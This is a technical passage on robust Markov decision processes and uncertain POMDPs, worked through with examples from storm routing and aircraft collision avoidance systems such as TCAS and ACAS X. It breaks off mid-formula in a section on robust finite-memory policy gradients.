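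### How far a wrong model can mislead

The simulation lemma bounds the loss caused by model error in any MDP. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within a total-variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

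Let $V^\pi$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat V^\pi$ its value in the model. Both satisfy a Bellman equation with the same rewards, so the rewards cancel when one subtracts one equation from the other. With $a=\pi(s)$, this leaves

$$V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[V^\pi(s')-\hat V^\pi(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s,a,s')-\hat T(s,a,s')\big]\hat V^\pi(s').$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two values in any state. The first sum is an average of such differences and cannot exceed $\Delta$. In the second sum, the model puts at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability in the wrong place, and each misplaced unit costs at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible return. Therefore

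$$\Delta\le\gamma\Delta+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99. The highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about the values predicted by a model that is 99% right at every step.

The bound exaggerates, though. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the argument charges for a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step, which after 100 steps adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead tracked how much the true and modelled distributions still overlap after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. This gives

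$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

or about 49.7 in the example. No better bound is possible, because a system with two states attains it. In the model, the agent stays in a state with reward 1 for ever and collects 100. In reality it has a 1% chance per step of dropping into a state with reward 0 that it can never leave, and it collects about 50.3.

A designer who plans with the wrong model cares less about the predicted value than about the loss from following the model's best policy instead of the truly best one. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the value error $\Delta$, because the model may undervalue the best policy by $\Delta$ and overvalue the chosen one by $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 49.7$, the bound is 99.4, again almost 100.

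These are worst cases, because the simulation lemma assumes an equally large error everywhere, in the most harmful direction. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expands the recursion above step by step, which turns the value error into a discounted sum of the one-step errors along the path the policy takes. An error in a state that the policy rarely visits therefore adds little to this sum. The paper concludes that further progress has to come from training simulators to be accurate where accuracy matters for a policy.

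### Four kinds of uncertainty set

For a given state and action, let $\hat p$ be the nominal distribution over next states. An uncertainty set contains every distribution $p$ close enough to $\hat p$, and the main kinds of set differ in how they measure closeness.

| Set | Condition on $p$ |
|---|---|
| Interval | $\ell(s')\le p(s')\le u(s')$ for each next state $s'$ |
| $L_1$ | $\sum_{s'}\lvert p(s')-\hat p(s')\rvert\le d$ |
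| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\dfrac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le\delta$ |
| Wasserstein | $\min_{\kappa}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(i,j)\,c(i,j)\le\rho$ |

An MDP with the first kind of set is an interval MDP. An $L_1$ set limits the total error and is the same as a total-variation set of radius $d/2$. In the Wasserstein condition, $\kappa(i,j)$ is the amount of probability moved from outcome $i$ to outcome $j$ to turn $\hat p$ into $p$, and $c(i,j)$ is the distance between the two outcomes. The Wasserstein error is therefore smaller when a storm arrives five miles from its forecast position than when it arrives a hundred miles away, while the $L_1$ error is the same in both cases.

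A KL set measures error relative to the nominal probability, so raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.011 increases the divergence much more than raising one from 0.50 to 0.51. If the nominal model gives an outcome zero probability, so does every other model in the set. A KL set is therefore a poor choice when the nominal model may have overlooked a possible outcome.

### The worst-case backup

The robust Bellman equation adds a minimisation over the uncertainty set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ to the ordinary one:

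$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The agent chooses an action assuming that the distribution will be the worst one for that action. One can solve the equation by starting with any values and repeatedly computing the right-hand side from the latest values. Each round, called a backup, multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $\gamma$.

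Suppose an action can lead to clear air, a short detour or a storm, and the values of these next states are 10, 5 and 0. The nominal probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an average of 8. Now let each probability be wrong by up to 0.1, so that the intervals are 0.6–0.8, 0.1–0.3 and 0–0.2. Suilen and colleagues describe the standard way to find the worst case. One first gives every outcome its lowest probability, here 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and has 0.3 left to distribute. The worst outcome gets as much as its interval allows, so the storm rises to 0.2. The remaining 0.1 goes to the next worst, and the detour rises to 0.2. The result is

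$$0.6\times10+0.2\times5+0.2\times0=7 .$$

For an $L_1$ set, nature moves probability $d/2$ from the best outcomes to the worst one. With $d=0.2$, this gives the same distribution and the same value of 7, as does a Wasserstein set with $\rho=0.2$ if neighbouring outcomes are a distance of 1 apart. A KL set just large enough to contain this distribution ($\delta\approx0.046$) gives a slightly lower value of 6.93, because nature also makes the detour more likely, with probabilities of about 0.57, 0.25 and 0.18.

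The KL minimum looks like a harder calculation, since nature can adjust every probability at once. But it equals the maximum of a function of one number $\lambda$,

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\delta\Big\},$$

which a computer finds quickly by repeatedly halving an interval. On this basis Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, wrote that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". On the aircraft problem the robust calculation took 8.32 seconds and the ordinary one 3.83. The number of storms is a more serious obstacle, because every additional storm doubles the number of weather states, and Nilim and colleagues considered about ten the practical limit.

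They report that the robust policy has almost 10% less delay than the ordinary one when the storm probabilities are uncertain, and that both do much better than flying around the zone. If the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model, the two policies are the same. According to the 2005 article, the robust policy has a much better worst-case travel time even if the designer only guesses the size of the uncertainty. A robust policy optimises worst-case travel time, so with the correct uncertainty set it could not have done worse on that measure. These calculations do not show how the two policies would compare over a season of real weather.

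### Why nature chooses separately in every state

The robust Bellman equation treats each state-action pair separately. This is correct only if nature's choice of probabilities for one pair does not restrict its choice for another, a property called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if it is the product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. A solver can then find the worst case for each pair separately and combine them into the worst case for the whole problem. If the sets are convex, the computing time is polynomial, the best policy is a table with one action per state, and it makes no difference whether nature fixes the probabilities once or changes them during the run.

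Real errors are rarely independent, but the aircraft's robust equation allows a different worst-case storm probability for every position and heading, even though the storms don't depend on the flight plan. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of how pessimistic this can be. At every second step, an agent chooses between two routes. One is always open and gives a reward of 1, and the other is always closed and gives nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. If it tries one at random and then stays with whichever is open, its expected return is 49.3 out of a possible 49.7, with a discount factor of 0.99. A rectangular uncertainty set, which treats the errors as independent, also contains the model in which both routes are closed, so every policy has a robust value of 0.

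A weaker condition, $s$-rectangularity, lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other. Nature then has to choose without seeing the agent's action, and the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose that the first route is open with any probability $p$ between 0 and 1 and the second with probability $1-p$. Nature's best choice is $p=0.5$, and the agent can secure a return of 24.9, which is better than 0. Experience still doesn't help the agent, because both routes are equally likely to be open. The agent can secure the return of 49.3 only if the set excludes such intermediate values, nature has to keep to its choice, and the policy has memory.

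Without any rectangularity the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this holds even for convex sets. Computing the robust value of a given policy is also NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that turns a famous puzzle into this calculation. The puzzle is to decide whether a network of $n$ towns has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

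The towns become states, and the agent has no choices. It collects a reward of 1 each time it is in the starting town, so nature minimizes the return by keeping it away for as long as possible. Nature may choose any probabilities along the existing roads, provided that the probabilities of arriving in each town also add up to 1. This condition couples all the states and prevents the average time between visits to the starting town from exceeding $n$ steps. The return therefore cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It reaches this minimum only if the agent always comes back after exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip through all the towns. Computing the robust value would therefore solve the puzzle.

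Some ways of coupling the errors avoid this difficulty. In an $r$-rectangular set, every distribution is a known mixture of a few uncertain distributions called factors, and nature chooses each factor independently. A weather front that affects many positions could be one factor. Another approach, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often nature may depart from the nominal model. The solver can add the number of remaining departures to the state and then use ordinary worst-case backups. In the more general $k$-rectangular sets, nature's earlier choices always leave it with one of at most $k$ sets of options.

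*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies uncertainty sets with a single limit on the total error across all states. The paper points out that an earlier hardness proof does not apply to these sets, because the proof relies on many linear constraints at once. Problems with these sets may still be hard to solve for other reasons.

### Building the set from records

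The size of an uncertainty set can come from data. Nilim and colleagues assumed records of 100 intervals that began with a storm, which persisted in 80, and of 100 that began without one, in 25 of which a storm appeared. The most likely probabilities are simply the observed frequencies, 0.80 and 0.25. Other probabilities $p_{ij}$ explain the counts $N_{ij}$ less well, and the uncertainty set contains all those that do not explain them too badly:

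$$\sum_{i,j}N_{ij}\log p_{ij}\ge\beta .$$

A standard large-sample approximation gives the $\beta$ for which the set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence. With this $\beta$, the probability that a storm persists may lie between about 0.69 and 0.89, and the probability that a new one forms between 0.16 and 0.36.

The robust Bellman equation uses these two ranges separately, which makes the set larger than the data require. A pair with both probabilities at their upper limits fits the records so poorly that it would enter the joint set only at a confidence level of about 99.7%. Each additional row of the transition table adds to this excess. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that describing each row by separate intervals is worse, because intervals also ignore how the probabilities within a row depend on each other and can lead to very conservative policies.

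Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, construct such a confidence region from a recorded history of the system and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. Past records do not reflect later changes in the climate, so the designer has to use judgment to enlarge the region to allow for them.

### Learning without a model

Dynamic programming needs the nominal model, but Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, needs no model. The agent stores only a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, which is its current estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$. After each step, it moves this number towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached.

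A robust version of Q-learning has to estimate the worst case from the same single transition that ordinary Q-learning uses, and this fails for most uncertainty sets. With only one observed next state, the estimated distribution puts all its probability on that state. A KL set around this estimate excludes every outcome with an estimated probability of zero, so it contains only the estimate itself, and the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

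Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, avoid the problem with a contamination set, in which nature replaces a share $\eta$ of the nominal distribution with anything it likes. The worst replacement is always the state with the lowest value, whatever the nominal distribution is. In the example with values 10, 5 and 0, a share of 0.1 gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. With rewards instead of their costs, the update is

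$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma(1-\eta)\,V(s')+\gamma\eta\min_x V(x)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $V(x)$ is the largest $Q$ in state $x$. Wang and Zou proved that the estimates converge to the correct robust values and that they do so as fast as in ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. An earlier method by Roy and colleagues converged only for discount factors that were not too close to 1. In Wang and Zou's experiments, agents that trained on a wrong model earned much more reward with the robust update than with the ordinary one.

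This protection is crude. The last term of the update is the same for all states and actions, so in the final solution it shifts every value by the same amount and does not affect which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the one an ordinary agent would choose with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\eta)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$ this is 0.891, so the agent effectively plans about 9 steps ahead instead of 100. If nature can send the agent anywhere at any time, distant rewards are not worth much, and the agent does not prepare for any particular kind of error. For large neural networks, researchers more often train the agent against a second learning program that plays the role of nature.

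### How many samples robust learning needs

Researchers usually compare the data requirements of ordinary and robust learning in a setting where the learner can ask a simulator for a random next state from any state and action. Let there be $S$ states and $A$ actions, and let the learner aim for a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Ordinary learning needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

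samples, apart from constants and logarithms. One might expect robust learning to need more, since it has to prepare for many models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the answer depends on the shape of the set.

For total-variation sets, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, and when the radius $\sigma$ is larger than $1-\gamma$, it needs fewer by a factor of $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. From every state, nature can shift a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state. This limits how much the values of two states can differ, so estimating them takes fewer samples. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, robust values differ by at most about 9, while ordinary values can differ by 100.

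Chi-squared sets, which limit $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2/\hat p(s')$, give the opposite result. At a radius of about 1, robust learning requires $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as ordinary learning.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the wide gap between the upper and lower bounds for KL sets. Its bounds also depend on $p_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. The table compares the leading terms for a discount factor of 0.99.

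| Uncertainty set | Samples relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | one tenth |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 100 times |
| KL, radius 0.1, $p_{\min}=0.01$ | between about 10 and 60 times |
| KL, radius below 0.0001, $p_{\min}=0.01$ | the same |

For the third row, the best earlier upper bound was 10,000 times. These figures leave out constants, so they show how the requirements scale, not how many samples a given project needs. The two kinds of learning also look for different policies. With a total-variation set, the learner finds the best robust policy sooner, but this policy may earn much less than the ordinary one if the nominal model is right.

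Learning with KL sets can take many samples because of rare outcomes. With a KL radius of 0.1, nature can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to almost 4%. But a learner that has never seen the event estimates its probability as zero, and every model in the KL set around this estimate also gives it probability zero. The learner therefore needs enough samples to see rare events and to measure how rare they are. A total-variation set of radius 0.1 lets nature add ten percentage points to the probability of any outcome, even one that has not appeared in the data, so the exact frequency of a rare event hardly matters.

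If the KL radius is at least $\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is about 4.6 for a smallest probability of 0.01, nature can make any possible outcome certain. The learner then only has to find out which outcomes are possible. Wang and colleagues show that this takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, which are both necessary and sufficient whatever accuracy is required. An aircraft with such a policy would plan its route for a storm at every update that might bring one, regardless of how often storms had been recorded.

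## Aircraft collision avoidance with noisy sensors and unpredictable intruders

In the storm problem, the current weather was known exactly and only its future changes were uncertain. A collision avoidance system has to handle uncertainty about both the current state and how it will change. It has to advise the pilot in the last minute before a possible collision, using noisy measurements of another aircraft (the intruder) that may turn, climb or descend at any moment.

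*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the two systems that have become international standards. The older, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), came into wide use in the 1990s and follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if they come too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory in that direction that provides enough separation.

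Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both do and both pilots comply. But its rules rely on a single predicted path, which aircraft don't always follow. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instructions that contradicted their TCAS advisory. As traffic grew, TCAS also gave more unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict how changing one rule would affect the others. In the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting a successor, ACAS X, that doesn't need such rules.

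### A table computed before the flight

ACAS X chooses advisories from a table, which its designers compute by treating an encounter as an MDP. In the version for airliners, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Vertical advisories do not affect horizontal movement, so the state can represent that movement by this time alone, which keeps the table small enough to compute. The actions are to issue one of 16 advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or to issue none.

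In the transition model, the intruder accelerates at random according to a bell curve, and the pilot responds to an advisory after a random delay. The reward function gives a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It gives smaller penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, since pilots stop trusting a system that alerts too often.

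The table holds a value $Q^*(s,a)$ for each state and action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) explains that the designers compute these values before the flight by value iteration, which repeats the ordinary backup until the values converge. In ACAS X, the computer can work backwards in time, starting with the states in which no time is left, where the outcome is known, and using their values to compute the values of the states one step earlier.

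The resulting policy behaves in ways that a designer might not have written as rules. It issues no advisory when the intruder is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help. It also delays its advisory in some encounters at nearly equal altitude, because the intruder may soon drift clearly above or below, and an early advisory could send the pilot the wrong way.

### The QMDP method and its flaw

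The table covers uncertainty about what will happen next, but to look up a value one needs the current state. In flight, the tracking software supplies a belief, in the form of weighted samples of possible states. ACAS X averages the table over this belief and takes the action with the highest result:

$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

Suppose the intruder is above the aircraft with probability 0.6 and below it with probability 0.4. Moving away from the intruder has a value of −1, moving towards it −50, and waiting −10. QMDP averages these values over the two positions, which gives 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−50) = −20.6 for descending, −30.4 for climbing and −10 for waiting, so it waits. A system that used only the more likely position would descend.

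QMDP is fast enough for real-time use because all the hard computation is done before flight. Its flaw is that it assigns no value to the information an action would provide. The values $Q^*$ are computed for an agent that sees the state, so averaging them accounts for the present uncertainty but assumes that it will vanish after one step.

The tiger problem shows the consequence. An agent that knew where the tiger was would open the prize door at every step, so QMDP gives every action the same future value $F$. At a belief of 0.5, it values listening at $F-1$ and opening a door at $F-45$. It listens until its belief about the tiger's location exceeds 0.9, which takes two more sounds from one side than the other, and so happens to follow the best policy. If we add an action "wait" that has zero reward and gives no information, QMDP values it at $F$, chooses it over listening, and waits forever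 at a belief of 0.5.

This matters less for ACAS X than it might, because sensors keep measuring the intruder whatever the advisory. But the formula's assumption that the intruder's exact position will be known at the next step makes waiting look better than it is.

In flight, ACAS X also applies penalties to the averaged values for considerations that are hard to put into the MDP. One penalty discourages descents close to the ground. Another coordinates two equipped aircraft. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other aircraft's system then applies a large penalty to every climb. With several intruders, ACAS X computes the values for each one separately and chooses the action whose lowest value across the intruders is highest.

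### Simulation, stress tests and proof

Most of the evidence for the safety of ACAS X comes from simulated encounters. Analysts extracted real encounters from nine months of radar tracks over much of the United States and fitted two probability models to them, one for how an encounter begins and one for how it develops from second to second. They can then sample any number of new encounters from these models. The main measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires a ratio of at most 0.18 against unequipped intruders and at most 0.04 against equipped ones.

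The risk ratio can rule out a design. For a planned helicopter version, Katz and colleagues tested advisories that change only the aircraft's speed, so that it would stay on its approved route. Slowing down in a head-on encounter only delays the collision. In one set of encounters between cruising aircraft, the speed advisories had risk ratios 6 to 69 times those of vertical and horizontal advisories and missed the ICAO targets.

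Rare failures are hard to find by plain simulation. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near-collision, an analyst needs billions of runs to estimate the rate. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by generating dangerous encounters more often and giving them less weight in the average. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances and learns to find the most likely ways the system can fail. Collision avoidance was one of its first applications.

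None of these tests covers every possible encounter, as a proof would. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that the table is too large to check in full. It divides the state space into 29,212,664 regions, which gives at least half a trillion cases. They instead proved which situations are safe for a given advisory, whatever the table contains. If an advisory keeps the aircraft within those safe situations, no near-collision can follow.

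Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the intruder keeps flying straight. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may also manoeuvre, within a limit on its acceleration. They proved, with a computer checking each step, that an aircraft starting in the safe region always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The limit is needed because no strategy can escape an intruder that is more agile in every respect. The proofs also assume that positions and speeds are known, so they do not cover errors in the belief. They establish that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that ACAS X recommends it.

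The developers spent 15 months tuning the system, alternating between simulation and adjustment. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and airline pilots then used the system across the United States for nine months. This operational evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

Katz and colleagues report that by late 2025 the airliner version had a published standard, a technical order under which the FAA approves equipment, and matching ICAO guidance. The standard includes the logic as computer code, and manufacturers install the table instead of translating rules into software. Regulations still required TCAS on large aircraft, and both systems will be in use for a long time. The helicopter version was still under development. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS worked as designed. Katz and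 colleagues see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

### Intervals and finite-state controllers

The ACAS X table is computed using fixed probabilities for the intruder's accelerations and the pilot's delay. If pilots respond more slowly than in the model, or intruders behave differently from those in the radar data, the table is optimal for the model but not for the real encounters. A robust POMDP replaces the fixed probabilities with intervals, as was done for the weather in the storm problem, and keeps the noisy observations.

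When the probabilities are uncertain, the same observations lead to many different beliefs, so the agent has no single belief to act on. Neither the storm problem nor the ordinary POMDP has this difficulty. Existing methods that work with sets of beliefs are limited to small problems.

A finite-state controller chooses actions without maintaining a belief. It consists of a finite set $N$ of memory nodes, an initial node $n_0$, an action function $\delta$, and a memory update $\eta$. When the controller is in node $n$ and receives observation $z$, it takes action $a$ with probability $\delta(a\mid n,z)$ and moves to node $n'$ with probability $\eta(n'\mid n,z)$.

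The tiger policy that opens a door once one side leads by two sounds needs only three nodes, provided that the agent hears nothing when it opens a door: "even", "left ahead by one" and "right ahead by one". In the "left ahead by one" node, another sound from the left makes the controller open the right-hand door and return to "even". A sound from the right makes it listen again and return to "even". The controller contains no probabilities, so it acts the same way whatever the sensor's true accuracy is.

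A controller is also easy to evaluate. Under a fixed controller, the POMDP becomes a process without any choices if each pair of a state and a memory node is treated as one state, and interval backups then give the controller's robust value. The same construction simplifies the search for a good controller. According to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025), a controller with $n$ nodes corresponds to a memoryless policy on a model with $n$ times as many states and observations. No algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP when memory is unlimited. With a fixed number of nodes and no randomisation, deciding whether a good enough controller exists is NP-complete, which is hard but decidable.

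### A robust controller for 476,009 states

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, applied this idea to a two-dimensional collision avoidance problem. The state consists of the aircraft's position relative to the intruder, on a grid of 900 cells, and one of 100 relative speeds. Every second, the controller changes its own aircraft's acceleration and the intruder accelerates at random. The pilot responds with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90, and the sensors give the intruder's position only to within 300 feet. The aim is to reach the target while staying at least 400 feet from the intruder. The model has 476,009 states and 866,889 transitions.

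The method first fixes the number of memory nodes and builds the enlarged model, so that it can search for a policy without memory. It then rewrites the model so that each state involves either a choice or chance, but not both. In a choice state, the policy picks between two actions with certain outcomes. In a chance state, the next state follows from probabilities known only as intervals.

The next step states the task as an optimisation problem. Let $r_s$ be the guaranteed probability of success from state $s$, and $\sigma(a\mid z)$ the probability that the policy takes action $a$ after observation $z$. The computer looks for values of both that make $r$ at the initial state as large as possible, subject to

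$$r_s\le\sum_a\sigma(a\mid z)\,r_{s_a}\ \text{ in choice states},\qquad r_s\le\sum_{s'}p(s')\,r_{s'}\ \text{ for all allowed } p \text{ in chance states},$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. States with the same observation must share the same $\sigma$, since the agent cannot tell them apart.

The second condition is really infinitely many conditions, one for each distribution in the intervals. Cubuktepe and colleagues remove them with linear-programming duality, which turns a minimum over distributions into a maximum over a few auxiliary numbers. For intervals from $\ell(s')$ to $u(s')$ one can write the worst case as

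$$\max_\lambda\Big\{\lambda+\sum_{s'}\ell(s')\max(r_{s'}-\lambda,0)-\sum_{s'}u(s')\max(\lambda-r_{s'},0)\Big\}.$$

In the storm example with values of 10, 5 and 0, $\lambda=5$ gives 5 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, the same worst case as before. Any other $\lambda$ gives 7 or less. So if $r_s$ satisfies the condition for one $\lambda$, it satisfies the condition for every allowed distribution, and the computer only has to find one such $\lambda$. An earlier method by some of the same researchers had to solve an exponentially larger problem at this step.

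What remains is the product $\sigma\cdot r$ in the choice states. Both factors are unknown, so the problem is not convex and may have many local optima. The method approximates the product near the previous solution $(\hat\sigma,\hat r)$ by

$$\sigma r\approx\hat\sigma\,r+\hat r\,\sigma-\hat\sigma\hat r .$$

If $\hat\sigma=0.5$ and $\hat r=0.8$, and the new values are 0.6 and 0.9, the approximation gives 0.53 and the true product is 0.54. The error is the product of the two changes, so it is small as long as the new solution stays close to the old one. The method enforces this with a trust region, a limit on the factor by which any variable may change in one round. The approximation makes each round an ordinary linear program, which standard software solves quickly even when it is very large.

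After each round, the algorithm holds the new policy fixed and calculates its robust value exactly. If the value has improved, it accepts the policy and widens the trust region by a factor of 1.5. Otherwise it returns to the previous policy and narrows the region by the same factor. It stops when the policy meets the required success probability or the region becomes tiny. Because the guarantee comes from the exact calculation, the approximation can lead to a poor policy but not to a false guarantee. The method requires the probability interval of every transition in the model to lie above zero, so it cannot represent uncertainty about whether a transition is possible.

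Cubuktepe and colleagues tested their method on three intruders, whose probability of accelerating in a particular direction lay between 0.2 and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.4 and 0.6. For each intruder, the method found a locally optimal policy within minutes. The article lists the guaranteed success probabilities as 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76, respectively. This order is probably reversed, because the widest range contains the other two, so the best possible guarantee for it cannot be higher than for them.

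The policy made for the narrowest range guaranteed a success probability of only 0.55 against the intruder with the widest range. If the order is indeed reversed, the same policy guaranteed 0.997 against the intruder it was made for, and a policy made for the widest range guarantees 0.76 against the widest-range intruder. The widest range is then hard for any policy, and preparing for the narrowest range instead lowers the guaranteed probability by another 21 percentage points.

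In a second problem, a spacecraft had to avoid other objects by switching between 36 orbits. Memory helped, as a controller with five memory nodes changed orbit 4 times, compared with 17 for one without memory, and its trajectory was half as long. Policies computed for single nominal probabilities had a worst-case risk of a close encounter up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the robust policies, which took about ten times as long to compute.

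### Training on the worst case found so far

Users of this method must choose the number of memory nodes in advance, and adding more can make the result worse. Each node adds variables to the optimisation problem and, it seems, more poor local optima. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024; European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) instead uses a neural network to determine what to remember.

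The algorithm alternates between improving a controller and finding probabilities under which it performs especially badly. It starts from a POMDP whose probabilities lie in the middle of the intervals, computes a QMDP policy for it, and records the observations and actions in 256 simulated runs. A recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of 16 numbers carried from step to step, learns to imitate these actions. The algorithm then groups similar memory lists into at most nine clusters and treats each cluster as a node, which yields a finite-state controller. Interval backups give the controller's robust value. A linear program then selects one fixed set of probabilities from the intervals that is especially bad for this controller, and the next round uses that model. After up to 50 rounds, the algorithm returns the best controller it has found.

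The robust value can overestimate the true worst-case cost but not underestimate it. This is because the backups let nature use one probability when the controller is in the first node and another when it is in the second, although a real intruder doesn't know the contents of the controller's memory. A round of training is not guaranteed to improve the controller, so the search may stall.

The tests used a smaller version of the aircraft problem and three grid worlds. In Avoid, the agent must keep away from patrols. In Evade, it must get past a faster opponent, and in Intercept, it must catch a robot before it leaves the grid. In all four problems, each action has a cost of 1 and a crash or other bad state has a cost of 100. The table gives median worst-case costs over 20 runs for training on the selected worst-case models and for training on the middle model alone. Both used the same technique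 to turn the network into a controller.

| Problem | States | Cost if the agent saw the state | Trained on worst-case models | Trained on middle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 94.24 | 102.95 | 105.91 |
| Avoid | 10,225 | 18.05 | 20.19 | 18.83 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 31.19 | 37.96 | 36.64 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 16.99 | 79.71 | 110.47 |

Worst-case training helped a lot on Intercept and a little on Aircraft, and made results slightly worse on the other two problems. A simpler clustering technique improved the results on Avoid and Intercept to 18.51 and 56.20. With that technique, Galesloot and colleagues' algorithm also did better than Cubuktepe and colleagues' method on three of the four problems, including Aircraft, where its cost was 103.30 compared with 116.03. The older method did better on Intercept when it used three nodes, but did worse on all four problems when it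 used nine. It was also much faster, taking 19 minutes on Aircraft, while a more computationally demanding configuration of the new algorithm took about three hours.

Gathering information matters most in the Intercept problem, which also shows by far the largest gap to an agent that sees the state. Galesloot and colleagues suspect that the cause is the QMDP policies that the network imitates. These policies never act to gain information, so the network cannot learn to do so by imitating them. They also tried the fast informed bound, a more accurate method that takes the next observation into account, but it made no major difference.

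### When the true model stays the same

Intervals allow the probabilities to change at every step, but the designer often knows that they will not. For instance, a pilot may be quick or slow, but will not alternate between the two from one second to the next. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) defines a hidden-model POMDP as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. One of them is the true model for the whole run, and the agent does not know which.

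Since the true model stays fixed, the agent can use its memory to find out which model it is in. In a small example, an agent has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places while the wind sometimes pushes it south. It cannot see its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row. The best controller for any one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average in another. A robust controller with two nodes has at most about a 2% chance of hitting it in all three.

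To find such controllers, the algorithm RFPG (robust finite-memory policy gradients) gives every entry of $\delta$ and $\eta$ an adjustable parameter. For the action function,

$$\delta_\theta(a\mid n,z)=\frac{e^{\theta_{n,z,a}}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta_{n,z,a'}}},$$

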